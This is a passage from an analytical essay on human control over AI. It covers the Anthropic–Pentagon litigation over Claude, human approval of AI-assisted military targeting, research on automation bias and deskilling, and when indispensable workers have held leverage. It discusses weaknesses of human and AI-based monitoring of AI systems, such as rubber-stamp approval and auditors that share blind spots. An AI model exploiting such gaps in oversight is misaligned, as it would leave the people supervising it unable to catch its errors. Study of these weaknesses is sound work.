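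The government's best argument was that an army cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations it carries out. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to phone the company for permission to make an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument about operational uncertainty for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

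However, Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic had no access to it and could not see what the military asked it to do. The clause would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons only if the Pentagon honoured it.

The courts have split over Hegseth's designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the judges held, by two votes to one, that a supplier can pose a risk under that law without any bad motive. They reasoned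 that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. The dissenting judge thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Officials had already planned to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.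 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Neither court was asked to decide whether a person must approve an attack. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model.

### Seconds per target

A rule can require human approval without giving the reviewer enough time to think. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the magazine +972 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except his formal approval. Reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the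 system's identifications were wrong.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10% were errors, 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. The Israeli army disputed Abraham's account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's figures describe what some officers said they did early in the war, and nobody outside the army can check how typical this was.

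American targeting staff have worked towards similar speeds. The army corps that did its targeting with Maven and about 20 people aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour, according to Emelia Probasco's 2024 study. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Some of the decisions would be to reject a target, and a decision about a radar that analysts have watched for weeks may take only a few seconds. Still, 72 seconds is too short for an officer to obtain new information about an unfamiliar building.

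The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Washington Post reported in March that the tools included Maven, with Claude built into it. Neither report states how long officers spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

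A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab drew attention to this use of AI. The established facts are about the campaign as a whole and do not show whether AI suggested the school as a target, helped to check it, or was not involved.

On 16 September a human-rights commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Oliverio, she said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. The Pentagon treats speed as a benefit, and in its 2023 plan for adopting AI it called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

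### Is approval a safeguard?

Those who regard human approval as a moral and legal minimum point out that the laws of war apply to people. These laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. An essay for the Hoover Institution reports a wide consensus that only humans can be responsible for a weapon's effects, and many people conclude that a machine must never choose to kill somebody. Approval also gives a named person the chance to refuse. An officer may recognise a surrender or doubt an alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a computer reported incoming American missiles.

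The usual reply is that people can be responsible for an attack without approving each target. A gunner who shells a set of coordinates never sees who is there, but the commander who ordered the fire is still responsible for it. Santoro would extend this responsibility to engineers, buyers and commanders, and would distinguish honest mistakes from negligence, as military law already does. But if a hundred people each do an acceptable job and the weapon destroys a school, there may be nobody to punish. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that responsibility becomes more diffuse as weapons grow more autonomous. Requiring a person to approve each target prevents this, though it can make a junior officer take the blame for a bad system.

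Kahn thinks that a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". People tend to trust automated systems too much, and their interventions can make matters worse. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, for example, the pilot has to keep both hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than a pilot can. If voters and generals believe that human approval prevents wrongful attacks, they may accept a system they would otherwise reject.

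Targeting differs from an F/A-18 take-off in ways that weaken the comparison. Everyone agrees on what a good take-off is, and engineers can measure it thousands of times. Disputes about targeting are often about facts that the computer doesn't have, such as who moved into a house last week, and an officer who knows them can improve on the machine. Annett and Giordano accordingly define meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. They propose compulsory human checks when a decision passes set thresholds of escalation, and logs that auditors can inspect.

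Such logs would help show whether approval was a formality. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers reject only 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret when nobody knows the error rate, because the recommendations might be mostly correct.

The lack of time for review is also partly a choice. Reviewing each of Lavender's 37,000 names for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours, or ten weeks of work for 46 analysts. A large army could find 46 analysts if its commanders wanted real reviews, although half an hour might not be enough and a delay could let some targets escape.

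### Judgement before the battle

Santoro would move most of the judgement to an earlier stage. In his example, soldiers know only that a threat involves a white van, and an officer would go by the van's route, timing and behaviour. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide an officer. If the situation is too new for the model, he argues, a tired officer with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. He thinks leaders should decide in advance, as a matter of policy, how many harmless vans an army is willing to hit to stop one real threat.

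The policy can be written as a threshold. If H is the harm of attacking a harmless van and T is the harm of letting a real threat through, an attack is justified only when the probability that the van is a threat exceeds

H / (H + T)

If leaders consider the first mistake nine times as bad as the second, the threshold is 90%. A machine would apply that threshold consistently, whereas two frightened soldiers might apply very different ones.

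The threshold is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose one white van in 100 is a threat, and software flags 95% of the threats and 5% of the harmless vans. Among 10,000 vans, it flags 95 threats and 495 harmless vans, so a flagged van has only a 16% chance of being a threat. Human approval adds little if the person only watches the same video, but it might prevent an attack on a harmless van if the person can call the patrol that searched it ten minutes earlier. Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, which he explicitly assumes.

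Another weakness of judgement in advance is that an enemy can learn the rules. If vans that stop at markets are never attacked, fighters will stop at markets. Engineers can change the rules, but until they do, every weapon that uses them has the same flaw. Santoro would have operators watch for such failures across the whole system instead of checking individual targets. That is a more sensible use of their time, but it is close to the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

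The Hoover essay similarly recommends looking at a weapon's whole life, because people have the most control when they decide whether to build it and how to test it. It cites aviation, where investigators trace a crash to bad training or a faulty part. This will be harder in war, because the enemy may hold the crash site, the software may be secret, and the armed force under investigation may control the logs.

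Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate depend less on predicting every situation. If a group of drones makes mistaken attacks at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour of searching, halving both the area and the time cuts the expected number of mistaken attacks by three-quarters. A commander can also choose an area that scouts have just checked for civilians. But a tightly limited weapon finds fewer targets, and a mobile enemy may leave the area before the weapon arrives.

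An army can combine these measures by testing a weapon thoroughly, confining it to a small area and requiring approval when there is time.

### When a rival does not wait

Human approval is easy to require when the target is a bridge. Planners may have studied it for days, so another ten minutes makes no difference. Approval is much harder to require in defence against a large raid. If 200 drones arrive within ten minutes and each approval takes 72 seconds, the defender needs 24 officers approving shots without a pause. Few commanders would let drones through because an officer was busy, and Directive 3000.09 already makes it easier to field supervised automatic weapons against such raids.

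Between these extremes, the rule is hardest to follow when radio links are jammed. A drone that needs approval at the last moment cannot attack if it loses its link. With machine-vision guidance like Ukraine's, the pilot gives approval earlier, when selecting the target, and the drone can then attack without the link. But if the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian walks into view.

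An army has reasons to keep requiring human approval of attacks even if its enemy stops. Mistaken attacks waste ammunition, drive away allies and kill the army's own soldiers, which matters even to a commander who cares nothing for foreign civilians. On purely military grounds, approval is worth keeping when the mistakes it prevents would harm the army more than the loss of targets that escape during the delay. Better software weakens this case because approval then prevents fewer mistakes but causes the same delay.

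Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for keeping human approval, because a country could be destroyed after a single mistaken launch of its own, whether or not its rival also requires human approval. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A similar agreement on drones would be much harder to trust. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and an army could remove the requirement with a software update on the first day of a war. Even if both sides would prefer to keep the rule, each might drop it for fear that the other will. Shared records of each approval would help, but armies are unlikely to show their targeting logs to an enemy.

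The Pentagon is preparing for this kind of competition. The approved mission of its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent quotes, includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". As the number of weapons grows, approving every shot will either require more officers or leave less time for each decision. The Pentagon could also decide, without changing the directive, that approval at launch is an "appropriate" level of judgement.

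## How well people handle the rare cases left to them

Requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions or watch it work only helps if that person notices when the machine is wrong. During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a plain clock face whose pointer moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

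Rarity causes mistakes even when people aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%, largely because they gave up searching sooner.

People also check a machine less when it behaves consistently. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers noticed 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low.

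Machines in these experiments fail far more often than those in a well-run plant or airliner, because researchers cannot wait years for a failure. Real operators have stronger reasons to pay attention than the volunteers, but may still do worse because they see failures so rarely.

### Taking back control

After noticing a failure, a person has to do the machine's job. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. When the system failed, people took longer to decide for themselves if it had been making every decision than if it had only been advising them. With full automation, they had seen what was on the screen but understood less of what it meant, probably because they had been watching passively.

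*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a later experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task through several automation failures. They gained most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, this arrangement made recovery harder.

Drivers have the same difficulty at higher speed. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car when nothing was wrong, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, the quickest driver would have travelled 57 metres before taking over and the slowest about 770. A warning time based on the average driver would therefore be much too short for some.

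In a simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers had five or seven seconds to take over from the automation and avoid an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again, which is more than a kilometre at motorway speed. A car that can stop safely by itself avoids the problem, since nobody has to take the wheel while it is moving.

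### What pilots forget

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all automatic aids switched off.

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. They could still scan the instruments and move the controls, but they had the most trouble with speed when a machine did part of the job. After an abandoned landing, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand while an automatic throttle ran the engines, compared with 2 of 32 when the same pilots did everything themselves.

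The pilots did worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight computer, but none still practised it. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

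About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Performance on the mental tasks was linked to how often a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was flying.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and concluded that automation does erode fine control. Casner's pilots were a small group of volunteers who may have been more confident of their flying than most, so I would not treat their better-preserved hand-eye skills as typical.

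### Advice from a machine

Many machines now advise instead of acting, so a person has to decide whether to believe them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supposed AI or human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%.

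In the practice rounds, people got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice even when it meant changing their answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

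Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Only about half the rounds contained correct advice, so this would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

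In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI again with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, people will become worse at judging when to overrule machines as the machines become more accurate than they are.

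The pattern has continued with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Peer review is slow, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This favours giving people the exceptions over having them review everything, though the study did not test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

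These averages give every mistake the same weight, which can hide the value of a person who catches a rare disaster. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches 60 of them but wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 new mistakes and brings the total to 238. The reviewer is still worth having if catching a machine's mistake prevents more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongful overruling causes. That is plausible if the reviewer could stop an attack on an airliner and a wrongful overruling would only cause a short delay.

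### Losing skills and failing to gain them

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy can use software that marks suspicious spots on the video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without this software, before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomized and each period lasted only three months, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall.

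Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. These results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The software had not helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also describes the evidence as reassuring. A loss of skill is possible but far from established.

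The evidence is stronger that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. One group could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That group was not significantly faster, and it scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill closest to handling exceptions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

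Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The programmers chose their own methods, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn.

Randomised trials described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gave similar results. In one trial of about 1,000 high-school students, those with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In another, 968 people practised empathetic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation. AI seems to help people learn when they still do the work themselves.

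### Where the next experts come from

If automating junior work cuts off the supply of future experts, as Catalini and colleagues warn, the shortage will take years to appear. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 experts who each serve for 20 years after five years as a junior, 50 retire and are replaced every year. If firms halve their junior intake, the number of experts stays the same for five years, then falls by 25 a year for the next 20 years, to 500.

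Firms may cause such a shortage even though it hurts them all. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers can take their skills to other employers, so no firm counts the full value of training them. Cheaper automation removes junior tasks, but it also helps managers create new ones. If people learn enough on the job, the economy can settle in one of two states. In one, skilled managers keep creating work from which juniors learn. In the other, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", automation removes the junior work and the supply of skilled managers dwindles. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones.

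Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that the supply of experts can shrink even if markets work perfectly. In their model, a junior's pay cannot exceed the cost of automating the job. Cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive, so their pay rises. If senior work has a weight of 0.6 in production, the two are related by

senior pay = 0.6 × (0.4 / junior pay)^(2/3)

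The table shows how this affects the value of a career, with senior pay discounted by a third because it comes years later.

| Automation | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value at the start of a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Saves 10% of the cost of a junior | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Saves 50% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

A small saving makes the career slightly less attractive, so fewer people enter it and long-run output falls, but a large saving makes it more attractive if young people can borrow to get through the early years of low pay. People who are already senior gain in both cases, and they may be the ones who decide what to automate.

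Asriyan and colleagues tested their model on American industries that adopted robots. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce got older and pay rose more steeply with age. AI could differ from robots by learning the senior work too. If it did so before the current experts retired, industries would need fewer experts and the shortage of juniors would matter much less.

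### Petrov, the Patriots and Air France 447

Accidents and near misses put people under pressures that no laboratory can reproduce. The best-known cases differ in what the machine got wrong and how much the people involved could know.

| Case | What the machine did | What the people knew | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet early-warning centre, September 1983 | Reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches | The system was new, and five missiles seemed too few for a real attack | Minutes | Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm |
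| Patriot battery and British Tornado, March 2003 | Classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar | The aircraft had not answered an electronic identification request | About a minute | Two crew killed |
| Patriot battery and US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, then fired automatically | A missile appeared to be coming | A few minutes at most | Pilot killed |
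| Air France 447, June 2009 | Switched off the autopilot when ice blocked the speed sensors | The speed readings were unreliable | About a minute before the aircraft stalled | 228 killed |

Petrov could not independently check the satellite warning in time, because ground radar could not yet have seen the missiles. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about fifty-fifty. His knowledge of the system's weaknesses helped, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack of five missiles. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to act on his report, so nobody knows whether a different report would have started a war.

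The crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms, according to the British inquiry. False alarms were the greater danger. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war, while Patriots engaged about nine enemy missiles. If the system had misidentified one coalition flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms for every nine real missiles. Horowitz and Kahn also blame the organisation, which normally relied on the automatic settings.

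People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of a crew under extreme stress rejecting correct information from its combat system.

On Air France 447, the sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was losing lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crew never recognised the stall. French investigators found that the pilots had not practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

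The same investigators examined 13 earlier incidents in which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings. The crews kept control, and hardly anyone outside aviation has heard of these incidents. Famous cases cannot give a success rate because nobody counts the ordinary ones. If people handled 990 of 1,000 emergencies well, and the press reported all ten failures and one dramatic success, a reader would see a success rate of 9% instead of 99%. An organisation that hides its failures can make the rate look too high. Calculating the rate requires a record of every exception, including those that drew no attention.

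### Practice, alerts and second opinions

Drills prepare people best for emergencies that unfold as rehearsed. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots problems such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the problems arose as they had in training, but less reliably when they were surprised. Instructors can cheaply add surprise to simulator sessions by varying the timing and symptoms of problems. American regulators now require airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in simulators, which addresses the crew's failure to recover from a stall on Air France 447.

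Practice can also help with rare signals. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. An employer could do the same by planting faults in a machine's output and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

Doing some of the work by hand keeps people alert as well as skilled. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who briefly took a task back from the machine were better at noticing its failures afterwards. The drawback is that the machine may do the job better. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with the software and 31.9% before they had it. If they switched it off for one procedure in ten, their overall rate would fall to about 38.7%. It may be reasonable to accept that drop to keep a skill, but the patients affected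 should have a say.

Better alerts would have helped the crew of Air France 447, because the warning stopped while the danger was getting worse. Alerts can also include a measure of their reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still being tested. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI by making people think before they accepted its advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. People liked the most effective designs least, so an employer would have to require them.

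A second AI does not get bored, so it is well suited to monitoring as long as it does not share the first one's blind spots. Vaccaro and colleagues had an agent from a different model family audit the agents that compiled their analysis, and the auditor agreed closely with them. They warn that agreement does not prove accuracy, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even if a check of 30 papers found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

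A checker is most useful if it makes errors more common among the cases a person reviews. If the machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a person who reviews them all and misses 30% of rare errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did, catches 70. If a second AI flags 90 of the mistakes and 1% of the correct decisions, the person has 189 cases to review, about half of them mistakes, and at a 7% miss rate catches about 84. But if the second AI can't detect half of the mistakes because it shares the first one's weaknesses, it flags only 45, and the person catches about 42, fewer than the 70 caught by reviewing every decision.

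## When indispensable workers and soldiers have had power

Having an essential role does not make a person powerful. Suppose an owner and nine workers together produce output worth 1, and production requires both the owner and labour. One way to divide the output is the Shapley value, a tool from game theory. It gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the ten could join.

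If an owner and nine workers join production in random order, each party's share can be set as the output it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders. When any one worker is enough, the owner raises output from 0 to 1 by joining, except in the tenth of orders where the owner comes first. The owner therefore gets 0.9, and the workers split the other 0.1, or about 0.011 each. When production needs all nine workers, output appears only when the last party joins. Each of the ten is equally likely to be last, so each gets 0.1. If the nine workers bargain as one, the owner gets half and the workers share the other half.

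| Workers needed, out of nine | Owner's share | Workers' total if they bargain separately | Workers' total if they bargain as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Workers who can replace each other gain by joining together, but nine irreplaceable workers lose almost half their share, because joining turns their nine vetoes into one. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found a similar pattern in a model of one firm and two groups of workers, where the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements. In practice, ten parties with a veto each might never agree on how to divide the output, and then nobody would get anything.

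### Four conditions for leverage

The example leaves out time and force, which matter a great deal in real disputes. Adding them gives four conditions for leverage.

Indispensable workers have power only if the owner loses a lot when they stop working. The output of 1 represents that loss, but an owner with a full warehouse may lose little for weeks.

Indispensable workers have power only if replacing them is slow. If the owner of the business that needs all nine workers trains nine outsiders, so that any nine of the 18 will do, the owner's share rises from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53. The original nine's combined share falls from 0.9 to about 0.24. But the owner keeps losing output until the training is finished.

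The holders of the role have to be able to coordinate. Otherwise the owner can carry on with whoever turns up.

Finally, they have to be able to refuse without being coerced. The Shapley value credits workers with output because they could have stayed away. Enslaved people grew the cotton that textile mills depended on, but their owners could force them to work, so being essential gave them very little bargaining power.

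### Coal miners and railway workers

Coal miners met most of these conditions in the late nineteenth century. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers a new kind of political power because so much energy moved through so few places. Coal travelled by railway or canal to ports, factories and power stations, often along a single main route. Miners, railway workers and dockers could each stop the supply, and strikes tended to spread between these groups.

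Miners were also hard to supervise. They typically worked in pairs, with one pair in each chamber of a mine, and decided for themselves where to cut and how much rock to leave as support. Their strikes frightened governments. After a wave of strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany gave up Bismarck's hard-line policy and backed labour reforms. The following year about 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales. Mitchell argues that the threat to energy supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

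American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries between 1881 and 1905. That is better evidence of militancy than of leverage, because the next most strike-prone industry was tobacco manufacturing, where a strike could not cut off a city's power. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure leverage more directly, using tables of what industries buy from each other to estimate how far a stoppage in one would disrupt the rest. According to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, this "disruptive potential" had some effect on wages but little on how often people went on strike, perhaps because workers who can make a credible threat seldom need to carry it out.

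Governments learned to delay strikes while they prepared for them. In 1925 the British government subsidised miners' wages for nine months and used the delay to stockpile coal and organise volunteers. When other unions struck in support of the miners in May 1926, those unions gave up after nine days. The miners held out for months longer, then went back to work for lower pay and longer hours.

The more lasting answer to the miners' power was to switch from coal to oil. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to the Middle East for a pipeline that would bring more oil to Europe, and Mitchell reports that they justified this partly by the need to weaken the coal miners. Oil needs fewer workers for the same energy, and they stay above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipes replace railway crews. If a strike stops one oilfield, tankers can load somewhere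 else. Oil was also cheap and Europe was short of coal, so the miners' strength was probably only one reason for the switch.

Oil workers also had choke points. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut down the K3 pumping station, which supplied petrol to the other stations on two export pipelines. The shutdown was costly, and the strikers were organised enough to post guards to stop fuel from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah and their leaders went to prison.

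### The controllers whom Reagan dismissed

American air traffic controllers looked almost impossible to replace in 1981, because they took four to five years on average to qualify fully. On 3 August about 11,400 of a workforce of 17,272 walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, though other official counts differ slightly. As federal employees, they had no legal right to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who stayed out and barred the government from rehiring them.

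Replacing the air traffic controllers took years, as the union could have predicted. Herbert McLure of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986) that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to 3,400. Four years later it had recovered only to 8,300, even though a waiver let trainees qualify in about half the usual time. Broach (1998), in *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested more than 400,000 applicants and did not finish rebuilding the workforce until mid-1992.

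The strikers lost anyway, because the government did not need to replace them all. The FAA and the airlines had prepared detailed strike plans long before, and ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* puts the stopgap staff at about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military personnel. These 5,900 people, roughly a third of the old workforce, handled about three-quarters of the flights, partly by working very long weeks, while the FAA restricted traffic.

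Workers' leverage therefore depends on how soon the owner can get by without them, which can be within days even if full recovery takes a decade. The FAA lifted the last of its special restrictions in December 1983. Part of the burden of slow replacement fell on the controllers who had stayed. Four years after the strike, the centre that handles high-altitude traffic around New York had replaced only 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost, and its staff worked more than 54,000 hours of overtime in a year.

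Coordination also failed. The union had counted on every member walking out, but some stayed, and they gave the FAA its core of experienced staff. Without them, the FAA would have had only supervisors and military controllers, and much less time to train replacements.

### The dockworkers' strike of 2024

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to increase pay by 62% over six years, raising the top hourly rate from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025). Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, covered ports from Maine to Texas, so shipping companies could not avoid the strike by sending ships to a nearby port. The strike was legal, and President Joe Biden said he would not seek a court order to suspend it for 80 days, though he could have done so.

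The union and the port employers' group, USMX, postponed negotiations over automation until January 2025, and in February nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved the contract, according to Fortune. The contract text published by USMX bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment until the end of September 2030. The previous contract had the same ban, according to a 2023 S&P Global report on the union's campaign against automation, so the strike preserved an existing protection.

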